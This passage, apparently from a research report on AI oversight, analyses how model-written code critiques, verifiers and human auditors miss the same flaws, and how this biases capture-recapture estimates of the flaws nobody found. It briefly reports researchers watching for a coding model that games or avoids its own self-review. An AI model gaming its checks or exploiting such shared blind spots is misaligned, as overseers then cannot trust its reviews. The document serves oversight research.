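Critics often find nothing to report. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex reviewer comments on only 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. They call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start "treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety".

An empty critique is evidence that a program is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on the critic. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 accepted programs are flawed, so each program has a 2% chance of being flawed before anyone reads a critique. The table gives the chance after an empty critique from each of the two critics in that example, and from an AI auditor with the error rates that Dong measured over eight readings.

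| Critic | Flaws it finds | Sound programs it flags | Flawed programs among those without a comment | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 80% | 10% | 4 of 886 | 0.5% |
| Cautious | 50% | 2% | 10 of 970 | 1.0% |
| Dong's auditor | 30% | 16% | 14 of 837 | 1.7% |

An empty critique looks the same in all three cases, but it removes about three quarters of the risk when it comes from the thorough critic and almost none when it comes from Dong's auditor. An auditor who doesn't know the critic's recall can't tell how much to relax.

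A reviewer tuned for precision, like OpenAI's, makes this harder to judge. If it comments only when it is at least 57% likely to be right, as in the earlier example of a bug that takes up 30 minutes, it will leave out a suspected bug that has a 50% chance of being real. The developer then sees the same clean review as if the reviewer had suspected nothing.

The best evidence on how people respond to a missing warning comes from breast imaging. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but missed many when the mark was wrong or absent. Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a written message beside the mammogram and found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer. If that holds for code, auditors could search differently after reading "no problems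 found" than after reading "no problems found in the three functions tested".

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a study in which AI was the first reader and humans were the second. The human readers missed cancer in 45 readings. In 13 of these, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer and the person dismissed it, which is under-reliance. In the other 32, the AI had also missed it. Some of those cancers may have been too hard for anyone to see, so the count doesn't show how many the readers would have found without the AI.

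None of the code review experiments described so far showed people a critique that reported no problems. A company could test this using programs with seeded flaws that its critic misses. It would show half of its auditors the message "no problems found" and the other half no message, then compare how many flaws each group finds.

As with the mammogram software, whether the critic helps overall would depend on how many flaws it finds. If auditors found half of all flaws unaided but only a fifth after an empty critique, a critic would have to find more than about 38% of all flaws to make up for the loss, even if auditors confirmed every correct flag.

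## What independence means for an audit

If auditors who read a model-written critique catch more flaws than unaided auditors, the critique may have improved an audit meant only to fix bugs. But companies also audit to learn what their automated checks miss, and for that purpose it matters which flaws the auditors find as well as how many.

### Independence as a probability

Two checks are independent if one check's missing a flaw makes it neither more nor less likely that the other has missed it. The chance that a flaw gets past both a critic and an auditor is:

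P(both miss) = P(critic misses) × P(auditor misses, given that the critic missed)

For any two checks, the share of flaws that get past both is the first check's miss rate times the second's miss rate on the flaws the first missed. If the checks are independent, that second rate equals the second check's overall miss rate. Suppose a critic misses 60% of flaws and an auditor misses 50%. If they are independent, both will miss 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of flaws. But an auditor with the same overall miss rate might miss 75% of the flaws the critic missed, and then 45% of all flaws would get past both. An auditor who catches nothing the critic missed adds no detection, but may still reject false alarms.

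### Two sources of dependence

Checkers who have never been in contact can miss the same flaws because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recount a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee's theory explains how this can happen. If some inputs are harder than others, programs that share no code will still tend to fail on the hard ones. A critic and an auditor can share a blind spot in the same way, and both overlook the sibling folder in the "/safedir" function even if the auditor never sees the critique.

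Dependence can also come from reading the critique. An auditor who has read it is more likely to find the flaws it mentions, but may be less likely to find others, because it steers them elsewhere or they rely on it too much. Hospitals face a similar problem when two nurses check the same dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

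A company that hides the critique from its auditors removes the influence but not the shared blind spots. Switching to a very different critic may reduce those blind spots, but the new critique will still influence the auditors who read it.

Organisational independence concerns who employs and pays the auditor, and is separate from statistical independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that professional codes for auditors define independence in terms of people and money. An outside auditor with no stake in the result can still read a critique, stop searching and miss the symbolic link. An employee who works without the critique can be statistically independent of the critic, but a manager may discourage them from reporting what they find.

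### An example with 100 flaws

Suppose a verifier has let 100 flaws through, and a critic flags 40 of them. Unaided auditors find 50% of the flagged flaws and 50% of the others. Assisted auditors find 90% of the flagged flaws and 30% of the others. These rates are invented, but the pattern resembles that in the mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues, where readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

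| | Unaided review | Assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 40 flaws the critic flagged | 20 | 36 |
| Found among the 60 flaws the critic missed | 30 | 18 |
| Total the auditor found | 50 | 54 |
| Flaws that neither critic nor auditor saw | 30 | 42 |

Assisted review finds four more flaws in total. It also leaves 42 flaws that nobody has seen, up from 30.

Ghanem and Al-Bander measure dependence with a correlation, ρ, between the two checkers' misses. If a and b are their overall miss rates, then:

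P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

In the example, ρ is zero for unaided review. For assisted review, a is 0.6, b is 0.46 and P(both miss) is 0.42, so ρ is about 0.59. A company that multiplied the two miss rates as if the checks were independent would expect about 28 unseen flaws instead of 42.

Dependence does not always reduce the number of flaws people find. Suppose the critique helped auditors with the flagged flaws but did not affect their search for the rest. They would find 36 of the flagged flaws and 30 of the others, 66 in all, and the number of unseen flaws would stay at 30. The auditors' misses would still depend on the critic's, since they would miss 10% of the flagged flaws and 50% of the others. That audit would find more flaws than the unaided one but would give a much worse estimate of how many remain.

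### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists count animals by capture and recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, then roughly a fifth of all the fish in the lake do too. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the idea's use in software to Mills, who in 1972 proposed seeding programs with artificial bugs. A year later, Basin replaced the artificial bugs with the ones that another tester had found. With a critic and an auditor, the formula is:

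Total flaws = (critic's finds × auditor's finds) / flaws that both found

In the unaided audit, this gives 40 × 50 / 20 = 100, which is correct. The two lists contain 70 different flaws, so the company would also correctly infer that 30 remain unseen. The assisted audit gives 40 × 54 / 36 = 60. Its two lists contain 58 different flaws, so the company would infer that only two remain unseen, when 42 do.

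The estimate fails because the formula uses the flaws the auditor found to measure the critic's recall. The critic had flagged 20 of the 50 flaws the unaided auditor found, which implies a recall of 40%. That is the critic's true recall, so dividing its 40 flaws by 40% gives the correct total of 100. The critic had flagged 36 of the 54 flaws the assisted auditor found, which implies a recall of 67%, but the auditor found many of those 36 only because the critic had flagged them.

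Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of inflation in an experiment with 410 people. Participants labelled themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in quotes from community conversations, and some saw labels suggested by a language model. The researchers scored the model against people's majority labels. GPT-4's average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The task is subjective, so some people who adopted a suggestion may have been choosing between two reasonable labels. The effect would probably be smaller for code auditors when they can run a test.

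People who saw suggestions were no more likely to fail comprehension questions about the task than people who didn't, and most groups that saw suggestions felt more confident. A company therefore can't rely on such questions or on its auditors' confidence to tell whether a critique has influenced their verdicts.

A wrong estimate can lead a company to stop auditing too early. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) considers teams that inspect a document again unless they have found a set share of its estimated flaws, either 57% or 70%. The assisted audit would appear to have found 58 of 60 flaws, or 97%, so a company using the 70% threshold would stop even though 42% of the actual flaws remained.

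The estimate fails even if the critique only helps auditors. In the version of the example where assisted auditors found 66 flaws, the formula gives 40 × 66 / 36, or about 73. The lists contain 70 different flaws, so the estimate implies that about three remain, when there are actually 30.

### Flaws that the critic hands over

Epidemiologists face this problem when they count people who appear on several official lists. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) examine estimates of the number of problem drug users in England, based on lists from treatment services, arrests and probation. Someone may be on both the arrest and treatment lists because the criminal justice system referred them to treatment. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured" and compare them to fish that are caught in a net, set aside and counted again in the next catch. Those fish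 provide no information about how many are left in the lake. Similarly, when an auditor confirms a flaw they would have missed without the critique, the match between the auditor's list and the critique's provides no information about how many flaws remain.

The data from an assisted audit aren't enough to correct statistically for the critique's influence. The audit produces only three counts: the flaws that both the critic and the auditor found, those that only the critic found and those that only the auditor found. These counts can't determine the four unknowns in a model that allows for influence, which are the total number of flaws, the critic's recall, the auditor's recall on flagged flaws and the auditor's recall on the others.

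More lists do not necessarily solve the problem. With three lists of drug users, Jones and colleagues found four models that fitted the data perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing among them required knowing how people moved between the lists. A company would likewise need outside evidence of how the critique affects its auditors, such as a comparison with auditors who did not see it.

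### The formula's other assumptions

Unaided review meets only one of the formula's requirements, and the others can fail too.

| Assumption | Does it hold when a critic and an auditor check the same work? |
|---|---|
| The set of flaws stays the same | Yes, if both examine the same version |
| Someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw | Usually, but it can take judgment |
| Every flaw on the lists is real | Only after someone has removed the hallucinated flaws |
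| Every flaw is equally easy to find | Rarely |
| Neither checker uses the other's results | Yes in unaided review, no in assisted review |

Hallucinated flaws can raise the estimate. If the critic in the example also reported ten problems that do not exist, and nobody removed them, the unaided estimate would rise from 100 to 50 × 50 / 20 = 125. Specialisation can also raise it, because an auditor who deliberately looks for the kinds of flaws that critics tend to overlook will share fewer finds with the critic.

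Differences in how hard flaws are to find usually lower the estimate, even if the auditor has never seen the critique. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and 50 are hard. The critic finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the unaided auditor finds 80% and 20%. Their totals are 40 and 50, as before, but they now find 29 of the same flaws instead of 20, because both mostly find easy ones. The formula gives 40 × 50 / 29, or about 69. Since they have found 61 different flaws between them, the company would infer that about eight remain, when there are actually 39.

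El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated this effect for two equally able inspectors and a document with 30 flaws. The inspectors were nine times as likely to find an easy flaw as a hard one.

| Hard flaws, out of 30 | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% too low |
| 10 | 33% too low |
| 20 | 60% too low |

The version of the formula recommended for two inspectors adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. This avoids dividing by zero when the inspectors have no finds in common, but it does not correct for influence. In the example with 100 flaws, it estimates about 99 flaws for the unaided audit and 60 for the assisted one.

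Tests with real reviewers support this. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA who had inspected requirements documents with known flaws. The capture-recapture estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors, whereas a critic and one auditor make only two. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the remaining faults. A capture-recapture estimate from an unaided audit is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and a company should not treat it as precise.

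Biologists have models for animals that change their behaviour once caught, for example by returning to a trap for the bait. Briand and colleagues set aside these models, which depend on the order of captures, because inspectors have no natural order. Alpizar-Jara, Infante and Martins disagree in *Inspecções de software usando modelos de captura-recaptura na estimação de falhas*, arguing that one inspector's finding may alert the others to that type of fault. They suggest using these models to look for signs that inspectors did not work independently. Their evidence is limited, because the best-fitting model varied with how they grouped and ordered the inspectors. An audit with a model-written critique does have a clear order, because the critique exists before the auditor begins.

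Shared difficulty and influence can also produce similar final counts. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the auditor missed 39 of the 60 flaws that the critic had missed. In the earlier example, the assisted auditor missed 42 of 60. A company that knew only one of these figures could not tell whether the flaws were hard or the critique had misled the auditor.

### The 24% and the 6%

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that had been rated flawless, and their test has a similar difficulty. Second raters who saw CriticGPT's critiques marked down 24% of the answers it had flagged, while second raters without critiques marked down 6% of answers rated flawless.

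Three quite different explanations would produce the same two percentages, so the percentages alone don't show that the critique helped people find four times as many flaws. Each column below starts with 1,000 answers that a first labeller rated flawless, and second raters without a critique would mark down 60 of them.

| | Selection | Real detection | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the critic flags | 250 | 500 | 500 |
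| Flagged answers that raters would mark down anyway | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Additional flawed answers that raters catch with the critique | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Sound answers that raters mark down because of the critique | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Share of flagged answers marked down | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Under the selection explanation, the critic picks out answers that a second rater would have disliked anyway, so the critique changes no one's mind. Under the other two explanations, the critique changes the verdict on 75 answers, correctly under one and incorrectly under the other.

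The most that selection could explain depends on the share of answers CriticGPT flagged, which McAleese and colleagues do not report. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers or fewer, selection could in principle explain the whole gap. If it flagged half, selection could explain a rate of at most 12%. Selection probably explains less than these limits, since some second ratings are low only because raters have different standards, and no critic could predict all of those.

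The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The raters with critiques reported whether the critique had found a serious problem. The raters without critiques rated the answers again, and gave 6% of them a similarly poor rating. Raters might agree more often when asked directly about a particular problem than when rating an answer afresh.

McAleese and colleagues also found that they could catch more problems, with fewer hallucinated ones, by starting with the answers whose critiques their reward model scored highly. This suggests that the scores help indicate which answers are flawed. But the reward model was trained on contractors' ratings, so a high score could also mean that a critique is convincing.

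Selection, real detection and persuasion probably all contributed. CriticGPT found real bugs in other tests, and it also invented some. OpenAI could have removed selection by using only flagged answers and randomly choosing which raters saw the critique. Telling real detection from persuasion would also require a standard that the critique can't influence, such as a test that runs the code or a verdict from an expert who hasn't read the critique.

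### Why an assisted audit may not be a separate check

The argument that an assisted audit is not an independent check on the verifier runs as follows:

1. An audit is independent of the verifier only if the auditor is no more likely to miss a flaw that the verifier missed than one it caught.
2. Reading a critique helps people find the flaws it mentions more than the flaws it leaves out.
3. The critic is less likely to mention a flaw that the verifier missed than one it caught.
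4. Reading the critique therefore makes the auditor's misses depend on the verifier's.

The opening premise is a definition. The claim about what critiques help with is well supported, at least for correct critiques. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, critiques raised detection of planted flaws from 27% to 45%. Spadini and colleagues found, however, that a comment can remind people to look for similar flaws elsewhere. This would narrow the difference between mentioned and unmentioned flaws but probably not remove it.

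An assisted audit's independence from the verifier depends on whether the critic and the verifier tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the critic flags 80% of the flaws that the verifier catches but only 40% of those it misses. With the rates from the example, assisted auditors would miss 22% of the flaws that the verifier catches and 46% of those it misses. But if the critic flagged 40% of both, assisted auditors would miss 46% of both. The audit would then be independent of the verifier, though it would still depend on the critic. How often critics and verifiers miss the same flaws has to be measured, and the rate may differ between verifiers that run tests and verifiers that are themselves language models.

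Someone could accept all of this and still argue that finding errors matters more than estimating their number. In the example, assisted review finds 54 flaws and unaided review finds 50. With the same invented rates, assisted review would find more whenever the critic flagged more than a third of the flaws. A company that reported only the number of flaws its auditors found would also come closer to the true total with assisted review. Difficulty biases the formula even for unaided auditors, so a company might doubt that a rough estimate is worth missing any flaws.

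This is a good objection when the only goal is to repair what the audit finds and there is time for only one reading. But a company that has a critic can have someone check the critic's 40 flags separately. Combining those flags with the unaided auditor's list gives 70 flaws, compared with 58 for the assisted auditor's list. Finding the extra flaws takes extra work, because someone has to check the flags for flaws that the unaided auditor did not find. A fair comparison would give both arrangements the same number of hours.

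A better critic narrows the gap in detection between assisted and unaided review, but the estimate of total flaws is still too low. If the critic in the example flagged 80 of the 100 flaws, 14 would remain unseen after assisted review and 10 after unaided review. For the assisted audit, the capture-recapture formula would give 80 × 78 / 72, or about 87 flaws in total. The two lists would contain 86 different flaws, so the company would infer that at most one remained.

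Some decisions also depend on the flaws that nobody found. A company may need to decide whether a verifier is good enough to supply a training reward, or whether to pay for another round of auditing. If assisted auditors rarely find anything that the critic missed, the critic may be excellent, or the auditors may have stopped looking for flaws themselves.

### A protocol that grades independence

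Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that auditors of AI agents should grade independence instead of just declaring it. Their protocol scores an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales and takes the lowest score as the overall grade.

| Scale | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review their own work | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
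| Substrate | Which AI components and tools the auditor shares with the system | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | No shared learned component, and a separate source of data |
| Evidence | Who could have altered the records | The agent's own account | Records from an environment that proves which code ran |

The principal scale covers organisational independence, and the substrate scale covers blind spots shared by AI systems built from the same parts. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how such differences could affect an audit of an AI purchasing agent. Each figure below is the chance that an audit catches and reports a fault the agent missed, for the type of fault it handles worst.

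| Audit | Chance of catching and reporting the fault |
|---|---|
| Outside firm that uses the agent's own model family | 8.9% |
| Internal team that uses different models and a rule-based check, with the best evidence score | 51.6% |

In this calculation, choosing different AI components helps far more than hiring outsiders. But the figures depend on assumed values, including that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as expected detection rates for real systems.

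Neither scale captures the effect of reading a critique. The protocol gives an important check the highest substrate score if a person repeats it, because people share no model or software with an AI system. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the person and the system may still miss the same hard faults, and that no inventory of components would record this. They do not say whether a check counts as repeated if the person read the AI's findings first. Two audits with the same employer, critic and records could therefore receive the same grade even if one auditor read the critique before the code and the other never saw it. In the example, 42 flaws would remain unseen in one audit and 30 in the other. The calculations wouldn't show the difference either, because they leave out the human auditors' ability to find faults.

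The protocol caps the substrate score at 1 if a company withholds details of the models involved, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". That principle would suit critiques well too. If an audit report doesn't state whether the auditors saw a critique before they reached their verdicts, readers should not treat those verdicts as independent of the critic.

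## Whether critics and verifiers miss the same flaws

When auditors read a critique, the flaws they miss come to depend on the flaws the critic missed. If the critic and the verifier tend to miss the same flaws, the auditors' misses will also depend on the verifier's. Researchers can study this overlap before any person reads anything. It is probably greatest when one model does both jobs, and smaller the less the two have in common. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) sorts pairs of models into those from the same model, the same family and different families. Another case is a language model paired with a check that runs code.

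### One model in both roles

Using one model to write and review code is common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. LeadDev, a publisher for that audience, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This check protects against false alarms, but not against a bug that the agent wrote and then missed.

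Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to generate code and to review it. A misunderstanding that leads the model to write a bug could therefore also lead it to approve the bug. The researchers also watch for the model learning to game or avoid its own checks.

The researchers looked for signs of such problems by comparing model-written and human-written code. When the reviewer commented on changes written entirely by Codex, authors edited the code in response to 46% of the comments, compared with 53% for human-written changes. In a separate test on known bugs, recall fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code when the researchers gave the reviewer less compute. They conclude that the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective on both kinds of code.

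Trębacz and colleagues call these comparisons proxies because they have no clean way to measure the problem. The edit rate stays the same no matter how many bugs the reviewer overlooks. People may also give Codex different tasks from the ones they do themselves, which would affect the rate even if the reviewer were equally good at reviewing Codex's code and theirs.

The recall test covers only problems that an earlier reviewer had found. Suppose Codex-written code contains 100 severe flaws, and no version of the model notices 40 of them. The earlier reviewer found 50 of the other 60, and the new one finds 45 of those 50. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is at most 55%, which it reaches only if it also finds the 10 flaws that the earlier reviewer missed. Measured recall would still be 90% if there were 400 flaws that no version notices instead of 40.

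*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives more direct evidence against self-checking. When a model picked the best of its own candidate answers, it did worse than a consensus of other models on all seven benchmarks. Part of the advantage could come from having several judges instead of one.

### Models from the same family

Some developers avoid self-review by using a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this does not remove the bias. They asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

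The bias also extended beyond families. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They measured the resemblance with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42. (The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.)

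*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) comes closer to an audit, because its flawed items are real false accepts. The study used 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All of them had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole project and run code. The table shows how many of the 55 wrong patches each accepted.

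| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) |

More effort helped every model, but none caught much more than half of the wrong patches. Different models also tended to catch the same ones. Of 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort rejected the same 22, Opus alone rejected 7, Haiku alone rejected 5, and both accepted 21. If their misses had been independent, both would have accepted only about 13. The correlation between their misses was about 0.57. The patch under review explained 56% of the variation in catches, while the choice of model and effort explained only 5%.

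Even so, adding a second model could be a better use of money than more effort. Moving Opus from medium to high effort cost an extra 2.6 cents per review and caught one more wrong patch on balance. Adding a high-effort Haiku review to the medium-effort Opus one would have cost an extra 0.8 cents and caught five more. It would also have added up to four false alarms, and up to two of Haiku's rejections may have been unusable verdicts, which the study counted as rejections. Repeating a review with the same model looks less promising, because Opus never changed its verdict when it reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort.

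The labels are open to doubt because a model that classified the results afterwards judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue did not require what the failing test checks. Some apparent shared misses may therefore be two models making the same reasonable decision. Of the six patches where the requirement was clear, Opus at medium effort accepted only one. Shen also develops Trust My Bot, a tool that uses AI reviewers in this way, and another author belongs to the same project.

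A verdict also leaves out much of what a critique contains. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the feedback still described the defect. An auditor who read the comments and not just the verdict could have caught some of these defects.

### Models from different developers

Models from competing companies can make the same mistakes partly because they learn from the same public material. Shen and colleagues found that Opus could often reproduce the official Django fixes from the issue text alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches on issues where it remembered the whole fix, but 27% on issues where it remembered only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it knew, though the issues whose fixes it fully remembered could also have been harder to review. Other models also remember benchmark material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified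 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce fixes or details of the problem text for some of the benchmark's tasks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used two collections of multiple-choice results covering several hundred models.

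| | HuggingFace, 349 models | Helm, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair | 42% | 60% |
| If wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | about 5 points | about 13.5 points |

A shared developer therefore explains only a small part of the overlap. The figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often both are wrong. They matter most when a model grades without an answer key, because it is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

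Goel and colleagues found the same link with capability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice tests and on models that are now old.

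Later results are mixed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.59 between different models, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This is the opposite of the trend Goel and colleagues describe, so a company can't assume an overlap between its own two models without measuring it.

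Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether models could find flaws in finished work, which none of those tasks involved. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude, in a new session, found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Both models missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent, even though neither had seen the other's review. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total number of errors as 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. A company using it would infer that about 17 errors remained undiscovered, when 65 did.

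One review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, 52% against 57% on the documents where all the reviews succeeded, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using another developer's model. On code, Claude's reviews of its own work had the best balance of precision and recall. The measurements are also rough. Song matched findings to errors automatically, partly by Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews were in English. Claude also found as few as 29 errors in another run.

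*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) helps explain why switching developers may achieve less than hoped. The study gave pairs drawn from 15 models the same true and false claims to judge, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

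Shared misses depend on the checkers' miss rates as well as on the correlation between their misses. Suppose a verifier and a critic each miss half of 100 flaws. With a correlation of 0.36, they share 34 misses. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 31.5, while keeping it at 0.36 but using a critic that misses only 40% of flaws reduces it to 29. A company that chooses a weaker critic for variety could have more shared misses.

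Shared misses can become rarer even as models' mistakes become more alike, because each model misses fewer flaws. If two checkers each miss 40% of flaws with a correlation of 0.2, about 21% of flaws get past both. If their successors each miss 20% with a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both. But the second checker now misses 60% of what the first one misses, up from 52%, so comparing the two reveals a smaller share of each one's errors.

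People seem to differ from models more than models differ from each other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. This is only indirect evidence about shared blind spots, because a score isn't right or wrong in the way a bug report is. It suggests that an unaided human auditor could add more variety than a second model.

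### When one of them runs code

A test suite misses flaws that appear only on inputs nobody thought to test, while a language model can miss a flaw because it misunderstands the code, so a model is a promising critic to pair with a test-suite verifier. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and in 21 cases it identified the defect that made the patch wrong. The critic and the tests would miss more of the same flaws if a similar model had written the tests, or if the critic had learned from them.

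This shows that a model can find flaws that tests miss, but not that the model and the tests miss flaws independently. To show that, Shen and colleagues would also have needed patches that failed the benchmark's own tests, to see whether Opus caught those more often. Yang and colleagues' benchmark allows a similar comparison, with human reviewers in place of tests. The best AI reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs that people had missed than of those they had caught. Some bugs are harder for everyone to find. Models and tests could also tend to miss the same bugs if complicated cases are both hard to read and easy to leave out of a test suite.

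Letting the critic run code does not guarantee new evidence either. If it only reruns the three tests for the "/safedir" function, it will get the same clean result as the verifier. It has to identify the sibling folder as a possible problem before it can confirm the flaw by trying to open a file there. Shen and colleagues' reviewers often did this well, and 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a reproduction, such as an input and its output. But at low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of 90 reviews.

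### Audits in which models chose the items

Shared misses are most harmful when models decide which items people check. Suppose a company sends its auditors only the outputs that the verifier accepted and the critic flagged. In the earlier example with 100 flaws, the auditors would see the 40 that the critic flagged but never the other 60. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, disagreement between two models exposed only 39% to 43% of the errors made by the more accurate one.

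Better statistics on the models' answers can't uncover the remaining shared errors, as Gorbett and colleagues show with pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, we know without an answer key that they share an error. But if they both accept the same claim and reject the other, we can't tell from their answers whether they are both right or both wrong. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but from contradictions alone one could prove only that 2% to 11% were.

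When models all give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 cases of this disagreement among the 1,500 questions in a test of image understanding. The models could be wrong instead, because when two of them were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. The study therefore uses unanimity only to decide which questions people should check first. The method also can't flag a question if the models agree with a wrong key.

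Adding more models helps find more flaws. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the best single model exactly identified 13 of 24 known issues in a benchmark, and five models together identified 20. Requiring at least three models to agree reduced this to 11, fewer than the best model found alone. A company that wants to find errors should therefore have people review anything that even one model flags, if it can tolerate the false alarms.

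OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows how models can limit what an audit finds even when people judge for themselves. Its engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis, which reduced the models' influence on their verdicts. But they saw only the tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Among those tasks, OpenAI's agent-based review marked 200 as broken and the engineers marked 249. The gap was largest for tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. If the filter was similarly poor at spotting weak tests, many could remain in the tasks it did not flag.

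OpenAI's engineers audited only the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. On the other 362, o3 consistently produced code that passed the tests, and nobody checked whether that code was right, although those are the problems where one would look for false accepts. Shen and colleagues report that a stronger set of tests rejects 18.6% of the 39 AI agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's original tests, although some of the stronger tests demand more than the issue asked for.

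## Audit designs that keep part of the checking unaided

A company can use a critic and still have people do some of the checking without it. The company can arrange this in several ways, and can combine them.

| Design | What it restores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
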